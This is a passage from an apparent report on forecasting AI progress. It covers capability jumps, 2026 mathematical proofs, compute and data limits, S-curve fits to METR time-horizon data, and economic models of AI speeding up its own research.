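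Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that sudden jumps can also depend on chance. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point between models of the same size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that had not. The share of successes rose fairly smoothly with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see an abrupt jump. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. In such cases, forecasters can use the probability that a training run succeeds as the smooth quantity to forecast.

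Forecasters still can't rely on a smooth relation between loss and ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found a close fit to a straight line, after suitable rescaling, in only 39% of the cases it reviewed. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 review, concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

### Mathematics in 2026

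Proofs are an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP (2025), when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, and 20% by 2030 according to a summary by Victoria Bazir. Spread evenly over five years, 20% is about 4% a year. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

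In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records for changes in the pace of discovery. They judged that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but was hard to measure. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, though six of the seven Millennium problems were still open. Monthly preprints in combinatorics had roughly doubled since January.

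OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In October, AI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. He and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

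A smooth trend with a threshold can explain much of this run. If the difficulty of a group of problems follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year of AI progress, steady improvement will raise the share solved from 16% to 84% in two years. Under a smooth trend, weaker results should also come before stronger ones, as the quasi-Riemann proof did. General measures such as the ECI showed no comparable break in 2026, and METR's August data support the same conclusion. Counts of theorems and software flaws had risen, and each attempt at these either succeeds or fails, but seven measures of gradual improvement in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year.

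Higher spending could have made the threshold sharper. If each attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one proof, and 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance. A proof checker can reject the failures automatically, so a company can raise its chance of success by paying for more attempts, even if its model is no better. METR lists differences in spending as one possible reason some fields sped up more than others. It also mentions undisclosed progress inside AI companies, which could mean that the underlying ability did jump. No one has published a continuous measure of ability in research mathematics that would show whether it did.

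Even if the proof came because steadily improving AI crossed a threshold, forecasters should have allowed for it to come early. When they don't know how hard a problem is for AI, they can spread their probability over a range of difficulties. If the Riemann hypothesis seemed equally likely to need anything from zero to ten more years of progress, the chance of a proof in the first year was 10%. Solving one famous problem should also have raised the odds for the others, because it showed that such problems were easier for AI than most people thought. Yet *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He adds that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can dismiss it as one that happened to suit AI.

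### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. For exploiting flaws, it combined about 15 benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

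The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 organisations reported serious vulnerabilities at 142% above their 2025 level, and in May at 262% above it. But Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

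Thresholds probably account for some of the seven months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on single hacking challenges but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, which is the pattern the 100-step example would produce. Partial credit on several of the tests behind Epoch AI's estimate reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because an AI that fails early in a chain of attacks never reaches the later steps.

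Mythos's larger size may explain much of the rest. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos was on trend for its size and the time since earlier models, although the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. He also argues that Mythos crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills became dangerous. A seven-month lead can therefore matter a great deal to someone defending a network, even if it barely changes a five-year forecast of AI capabilities.

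### A separate regime or wider error bars

A forecast can allow for small, fairly frequent jumps just by widening its error bars. In the random walk for time horizon, the average gain is 2.4 doublings a year and the standard deviation is 1.5. A jump equal to seven months of average progress would add 1.4 doublings, less than one standard deviation. Allowing a 20% chance of such a jump each year raises the standard deviation only to 1.6. Even that increase may count jumps twice, since the average gain and scatter in past data already include them.

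Rare, very large jumps need a separate regime. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5% chance to ten years of progress, or 24 doublings, arriving at once. Widening the error bars to account for this would raise the standard deviation to about 2.3 doublings and widen the 80% range by half, even though the ordinary forecast still applies in 199 cases out of 200. The jump would still be more than ten standard deviations away, so the widened forecast would give it almost no probability. A separate regime leaves the ordinary forecast unchanged and states the 0.5% chance explicitly.

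Between these extremes, whether to allow for a jump depends on how the forecast will be used. An extra two years of progress is 4.8 doublings, which under the random walk is almost impossible within a year but fairly ordinary within five. If a forecaster gives such a jump a 5% chance of happening next year, the median and the 80% range will hardly change, but a safety plan that depends on the worst few percent of outcomes will.

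A jump also needs a separate regime if it is likely to change the growth rate afterwards. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those it coincided with a discontinuity. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with discontinuities had such a change, compared with at most one of the other 18. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the sample is skewed towards dramatic cases. Still, a forecaster who includes a large jump should usually give some weight to faster growth after it, because over five years the new growth rate can matter more than the jump.

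A separate regime is easier to justify when someone can name a mechanism in advance. Before the first intercontinental missile in 1957, rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and any rocket with enough range to cross an ocean had to travel at thousands of miles an hour. Grace points out that anyone watching both trends could have predicted the jump. An AI forecaster can look for similar signs, such as a training run far larger than any before it, or a task that AI still cannot complete even though it is steadily getting better at each step. In the second case, the forecaster can keep the forecast for the underlying ability on its trend but should include a jump, with an uncertain date, in the forecast for the task.

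## When to allow for a slowdown or plateau

A slowdown looks at first like an ordinary gap between models, while a jump can show up in a single release. Forecasts of a slowdown therefore usually rest on an argument about causes. One argument is that an input, such as computing power, will stop growing. The other is that progress with current AI methods follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, and is nearing the top.

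### How long the inputs can grow

Companies must order power, buildings and chips years ahead, which makes training compute easier to project than most inputs. The largest campuses under construction for a single AI company in 2025, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, were due to reach about one gigawatt in 2026. A gigawatt of capacity cost roughly $40 billion at 2025 prices, about $28 billion of it for computing equipment. The table shows what a company would need if its training compute kept growing fivefold a year and computation per watt rose 40% a year.

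| Year | Training compute | Power | Cost of the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 gigawatt | $40 billion |
| 2027 | 5 | 3.6 gigawatts | $140 billion |
| 2028 | 25 | 13 gigawatts | $510 billion |
| 2029 | 125 | 46 gigawatts | $1.8 trillion |
| 2030 | 625 | 163 gigawatts | $6.5 trillion |

In 2030 this one company would use about a third as much electricity as the United States does now, and the campus would cost about a fifth of a year's US economic output. Longer training runs could postpone the problem a little, but fivefold growth will almost certainly end before 2030. Money could run short even sooner, because spending in the table rises 3.6-fold a year and investors will support that only if they expect revenue to grow about as fast. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did grow that fast in 2025, rising 4.8-fold.

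Chips and power equipment can slow growth in compute even if they never run out, because larger projects take longer to build. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases tenfold every 17 months. If each tenfold increase took six months longer than the one before, growth would fall to 3.3-fold a year during the next increase and 2.6-fold during the one after.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) project in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that OpenAI's compute will grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They based this on projections of the company's spending that The Information reported in September 2025, and OpenAI's plans may have changed since.

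It is harder to say when data will limit progress. Patel and Han point out that nobody is generating another internet, and that curating a fixed body of text can improve it only so much. If synthetic data, text that AI models write for training, turns out to add little, the main source of the pretraining gains they measured will stall. They have no particular reason to expect this, and did not test synthetic data. They also suspect that careful curation matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, frontier companies depend less on better curation than the small experiments imply, but they still need a growing supply of text.

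### A worked example

Suppose that a share s of the growth in time horizon comes from compute, and that the growth rate of compute halves. For a quantity that had been growing fivefold a year, halving the number of doublings means growing 2.2-fold. The new doubling time and the delay to a milestone are:

D′ = D / (1 − s/2)

delay = (T − B) × s / (2 − s)

Here D is the old doubling time, T is the date when AI would have reached the milestone on the old trend, and B is the date of the slowdown. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every 4.3 months, and compute growth halves at the start of 2028. On the old trend, AI would reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) in January 2029 and ten working years in March 2030.

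| Share of progress from compute | New doubling time | Delay to one working year | Delay to ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 60% | 6.1 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 7.8 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| 100% | 8.6 months | 12 months | 27 months |

A horizon of one working month (167 hours) would arrive in September 2027, before the slowdown, so it isn't delayed. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower pace.

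None of these cases is a plateau. If compute stopped growing completely, the doubling time would rise from D to D/(1 − s), where s is the share of progress that comes from compute growth. With a share of 60%, that is about 11 months. With a share of 90%, it is 43 months, which most people would call a plateau.

By Epoch AI's figures, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so compute directly accounts for 54% of the combined growth. Its full share is probably higher, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

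### A published forecast of the delay

Whitfill and colleagues build that dependence into their model. Time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, and A improves through experiments that use compute E:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The parameter β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, and time horizon and compute have both been growing exponentially, then the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to that of compute. Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth, which corresponds to the 100% row in the table. When the model includes human researchers as a separate input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, which corresponds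 to the 90% row.

They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with each tenfold increase in compute multiplying the horizon by about 2.8. The line flattened somewhat at the top, partly because the larger Llama models had no more training data than the smaller ones. They don't consider the test decisive, and estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

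With OpenAI's projected compute, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 in the model instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. For a one-week horizon at 50% reliability, the delay is two years, or seven if each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before.

These delays are much longer than those in the worked example because compute growth falls by more than half and the old trend is slower, with a doubling time of seven months. A slower trend leaves more milestones to reach after the slowdown begins. The forecast of a late one-week horizon has already failed because it assumed this slow trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found in November,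 it would reach one month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown in compute.

The recent speed-up at Anthropic casts some doubt on strict proportionality, since METR is confident that compute growth did not cause it. Whitfill and colleagues' model also assumes that AI doing research can't make up for a shortage of compute, so a forecaster who accepts the model should apply its delays only to scenarios where that assumption holds.

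### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The S-curve argument doesn't require any input to run out. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which appeared in February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of its own sigmoid was far in the future.

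This curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling the time horizon of models released around that date gives an estimate of the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original estimates of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. A curve with its inflection point at about 100 minutes in early June would level off at a little over three hours.

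Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a reason for the slowdown. It treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the base model:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. When both are sigmoids, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens.

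#### What the theorem implies

Their theorem concerns a simplified product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before time zero, the product grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is approximately:

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

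Growth in this middle stretch can look exponential on an ordinary chart, because one technology takes off as another levels off. But on a logarithmic chart, the line becomes less steep after each inflection. With four sigmoids, the growth rate falls from four to three, two, one and zero. METR's trend has become steeper instead, which the simplified product can't produce. A more general product can produce a steepening trend if later technologies improve faster than earlier ones or new ones keep arriving, but then the past data are little help in predicting when the series will end.

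#### How well the curves fit

The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error on the same models used to fit them. The table shows this as a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 minutes |
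| Base and reasoning exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last row shows that the ranking depends heavily on how each curve was fitted. If γ₂ is zero, the model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so its best version should fit at least as well as METR's. The fitted version does three times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the product models to success rates on individual tasks and then scored them in minutes. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that their models have more parameters.

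Measuring errors in minutes rather than logarithms also gives the latest models nearly all the influence on the fit. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at eight minutes instead of four is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total squared error, while a curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188. The single sigmoid therefore depends mostly on models released within about a year of each other, and over such a short period an exponential and the middle of a sigmoid look much alike.

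#### What happened next

The single sigmoid had failed before the paper came out. On 19 December 2025, METR published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original task suite. Ge and colleagues' preprint, dated 9 February 2026, doesn't include that model. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the sigmoid's ceiling.

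The two-part model had to be tested over a longer period. If the horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would be nearly seven hours in early July 2026. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection, so the reasoning curve could raise this to about 13 hours, and the base curve might add a little more. By November the leading models were handling tasks of about 40 hours. The new task suite makes the comparison inexact, but the scale would have to be off by a factor of about three for the forecast to hold.

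Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they keep that caveat and call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Their more general point still holds, because a trend line can't show whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

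### Why early data can't show the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why such forecasts so often fail. The standard S-curve follows the equation:

growth per year = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the present level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to one and the curve is nearly exponential. Early data therefore give an estimate of k but almost no information about L.

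A slowdown would show up late in METR's data. If the horizon were following an S-curve with an initial doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, the doubling time would be 146 days when the horizon reached 10% of its ceiling. It would pass 161 days, the top of METR's 95% interval, only at about 19%, when the ceiling would be just over five times the horizon at that point. A forecaster would notice later still, because estimating a doubling time takes many months of data.

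Other S-curves show even less sign of a coming slowdown. Sandberg and colleagues describe curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Before any of them slows, curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 can be identical, so even perfect data could not tell them apart.

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation with a true ceiling of 1, taking five noisy measurements before the inflection point. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they gave the program the growth rate. But they had also set the program to treat every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely at the start. The midpoint of that range is the true ceiling, so even useless data would have produced a good average. They warn that the estimate from a single trial is far less certain.

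Fitted curves also tend to put the inflection close to the present. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, and a July 2020 paper expected COVID-19 to level off at 14 million infections, less than a tenth of the number by September 2021. Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid and reasoning curve also have inflection dates within seven months of their last data point. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection as a lower bound on the true ceiling, unless there is reason to think growth slows unusually early.

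Some trends do plateau. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Engineers could have calculated the limit of the last engine type, and economists could have seen that nobody would pay for the next one. Neither would have needed to fit an S-curve to past speeds.

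Astral Codex Ten proposes applying Lindy's law to trends nobody understands. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If AI's trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The chance rises to 43% if the trend began with the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. Both figures cover any change of trend, including another acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown should be lower.

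### Whether reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

A more specific argument for a slowdown appeared in 2025. Companies had begun by using far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase it very quickly, but only for a while. Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 2% of it. If reinforcement learning compute grows 25-fold a year, its share reaches 10% after one year and 50% after two. After that, it can't grow much faster than total training compute.

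If the doubling time then rose from 4.3 months back to seven, the horizon after two years would be about a quarter of what the faster trend implied, but it would still have grown almost 11-fold.

The boost was smaller and longer-lasting than some had expected. ryan_greenblatt had thought there were good arguments that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. The doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but there was no very large jump. Supporters of the catch-up argument believed that Grok 4 had nearly reached parity between the two kinds of training by then and that GPT-5 might have too. Yet the doubling time in November 2026 was about 110 days.

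Parity may have come later than predicted because newer servers made reinforcement learning more efficient, or another source of progress may have taken over. Outsiders can't tell which, because companies don't publish how they divide their compute. The argument still justifies giving some weight to a slower trend, even though its first predicted date has passed.

Reinforcement learning could also reach its limits on some kinds of work before others. According to Newsroom America, this training is harder to apply to work where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. A forecaster may need to allow for a plateau in such work while extending the trend in programming.

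### Whether progress costs too much to run

Progress would also slow if it depended on models using ever more computation on each task. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests testing for this by checking whether the cost of running a model on a task doubles faster than the time horizon does.

Suppose that an AI completes a one-hour task for $10, while a person charges $100. If the AI's horizon doubles every four months and its cost per task at that horizon doubles every three, after two years it will be doing 64-hour tasks for $2,560, compared with $6,400 for a person. The AI's cost will have risen from 10% to 40% of the person's, and about 16 months later the two will be equal. Beyond that point, longer horizons would have little commercial value, even if benchmark scores kept rising. If the horizon and the cost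 doubled at the same rate, the AI's cost would stay at 10% of the person's.

Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on such unsustainable spending. Claude Mythos Preview's fivefold higher price is a reason to keep checking, although one model's price can't establish a trend.

### Signs of a coming plateau

The following observations would justify giving a slowdown or plateau more weight.

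| Observation | Why it matters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cancel or delay data centres due in 2027 to 2029 | Compute growth will slow, and models will follow | OpenAI's 2025 projections had slower growth from about 2028 |
| AI revenue grows much more slowly than spending on compute | Investors may stop paying for larger training runs | Revenue at three leading companies grew 4.8-fold in 2025 |
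| Adding synthetic data no longer improves base models | The supply of useful data has stopped growing | OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling in November 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning takes about half of training compute, and its gains shrink | The catch-up is over | Companies don't publish the share |
| The cost per task doubles faster than the time horizon | Longer tasks will become too expensive | Redwood Research doubts that this explains most recent progress |
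| Research teams report that more effort brings smaller gains | Current methods may be nearing their limits | METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz |
| Real work improves much more slowly than benchmarks | Training may have reached the limit of what a computer can check | Naam finds this in OpenAI's internal data from June to October |
| Several companies' new models fall below trend on tests with room to spare | Progress has already slowed | Time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November |

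The last sign, new models falling below METR's trend, is the most direct but also the slowest to appear. Individual models scatter around the trend by almost one doubling, and the trend since 2023 rises by 2.8 doublings a year. After six months without any progress, the best model would be only 1.4 doublings below the line. If the pace had halved instead, the gap would take a year to grow that large. Orders for chips and power can give a year or more of extra warning, but they don't show whether a method is nearing its limits.

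## When to allow for AI speeding up its own development

Forecasts of a slowdown usually assume that AI progress depends on human researchers and their budgets. If AI automates research, it could speed up its own progress and make growth superexponential, depending on how fast research effort grows compared with how fast new ideas become harder to find.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation:

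dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown, λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If effort stays constant, the growth rate of A falls over time. AI companies have avoided this by increasing their research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.

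Feedback makes effort depend on efficiency. Suppose R = H × A^e, where H is what people and data centres contribute, and e is the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by 1%. The growth rate of A becomes:

(dA/dt)/A = H^λ × A^(λe − β)

The strength of the loop is F = r × e, where r = λ/β is the return to research. If F is above 1, growth speeds up even when H stays constant. If F is 1, growth is exponential. If F is below 1, growth fades unless H keeps rising. In the table, λ and β are both 0.5, H is constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

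| Loop strength F | Length of each doubling | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% longer than the last | 7.3 years | 25 years |
| 1 | the same as the last | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 16% shorter than the last | 3.6 years | 5.2 years |

In the last row, the equation reaches infinity after 6.3 years. In reality the loop would weaken before then, because e can fall as research runs into bottlenecks.

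A weaker loop still matters if companies keep hiring and buying chips. When H grows at a steady rate h, the growth rate of A settles at:

g = r × h / (1 − F)

A loop with F = 0.5 therefore doubles the long-run pace of algorithmic progress, and one with F = 2/3 triples it, but growth ends up exponential in both cases. A speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic is compatible with such a loop. A forecaster should distinguish feedback that makes the trend steeper from feedback that makes it curve upwards for as long as F stays above 1.

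### How strong the loop may be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold in ECI points. In Epoch AI's data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, then for the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

They compare this with a survey published in April 2026, in which Anthropic's engineers put their own speed-up at about fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high. If it were right, F would be 0.56, enough to multiply the long-run pace of algorithmic progress by 2.3 but not to make it self-sustaining.

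They expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Later reports from Anthropic don't clearly show a rise. Staff now speak informally of a twelvefold speed-up, three times the April figure. At 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic gained about 17 points in the seven months between the two figures, so the gain is again only about 7% per point. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the loop has passed the threshold.

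Better software can also make further improvements easier to find, even if AI systems do none of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) and Ege Erdil and others (2024), who estimated from past software progress that this effect is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

Better AI also speeds up AI development by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. In 2026, Davidson and three economists worked out how to combine such feedback loops and found that together they can pass a threshold that none of them passes alone. The revenue loop is slower because data centres take years to build, so it matters more for forecasts of the 2030s than for forecasts of next year.

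### When labour can't replace experiments

A common formula for combining labour L with experiment compute E is:

R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. The table shows research effort when AI multiplies labour, compute stays the same and a is one half.

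| How labour and compute combine | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 times the effort | 30 times | no limit |
| Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| Slight complements (ρ = −0.15) | 2.9 times | 6.8 times | 102 times |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Whenever ρ is below zero, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Then e falls towards zero, F drops below 1, and the acceleration ends until companies install more compute. A tenfold increase in labour is too small to distinguish slight complements from Cobb–Douglas, so we will learn little from the early stages of automation about where the acceleration stops.

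In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, but experiments clearly use a lot of compute. By one estimate they cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs.

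Uneven automation can have the same effect. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it can't. If AI makes the first process 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI is best at improvements that a computer can check quickly. Some algorithmic advances also help only in very large training runs, so they would be of little use if training compute stopped growing.

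None of these limits has clearly taken hold yet. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. In a July note on the paper for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve.

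### Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in research labour

In November 2026, Cotra estimated how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers by working backwards from METR's finding that progress at the company had doubled.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up in effective compute:

algorithmic speed-up = 1 + (m − 1)/s

Here m is the overall speed-up and s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. When m is 2, algorithms must improve three times as fast as normal if s is one half, and 2.5 times as fast if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. If m is 1.7, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI, algorithms must improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast.

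Cotra estimates the labour needed for faster algorithmic progress by assuming a Cobb–Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Effort then rises with the square root of labour, so algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Other assumptions give different labour estimates.

| Assumption | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
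|---|---|---|
| Labour has two thirds of the weight | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Labour has half the weight (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour has 35% of the weight | 7 times | 23 times |
| Half the weight, slight complements | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| Half the weight, strong complements | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

If labour and compute are strong complements, AI labour can't have caused a doubling in Anthropic's overall progress. METR's finding is therefore some evidence that they aren't strong complements, if METR is right about the cause.

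Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The size of this correction depends on r. Algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year, so after six months at twice the usual pace it is 1.7 times as high as it would have been. If r is 1, keeping up that pace then takes 1.7 times as much effort, which requires three times the labour, so the required speed-up in labour rises from 4 to 12. If r is 2, it rises only to 7. At three times the usual pace, the required speed-up rises from 9 to 81 if r is 1, and to 27 if r is 2.

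Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits the lower end of this range. A speed-up of 81 times is hard to believe. If AI has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, then either it did so very recently or r is well above 1. METR researcher Thomas Kwa gave a more cautious estimate in METR's *Notes* in July. He argued that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is compatible with a figure of 10, but also with much lower ones.

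A tenfold speed-up in labour achieves more than hiring ten times as many staff, because large teams waste effort on coordination. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes in the rest of the world.

By the same arithmetic, just keeping algorithmic progress at twice its old rate for a year would require AI's boost to labour to grow another ninefold if r is 1, or threefold if r is 2. The reported rise from 4 to 12 in seven months equals 6.6-fold a year, which would accelerate progress further if r is 2 but not quite sustain the doubled pace if r is 1. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends heavily on the return to research, which nobody has measured well.

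### The superexponential curve of April 2025

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have included automation feedback since *AI 2027*. One version of its April 2025 model extended METR's 80% time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave a little under half their probability to a superexponential curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^n, where n = ln(1 − 0.1t/D) / ln 0.9

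If the starting horizon H₀ is 15 minutes and the first doubling time D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite when t, the time since the start, reaches 45 months. The model also included a further speed-up from AI doing research.

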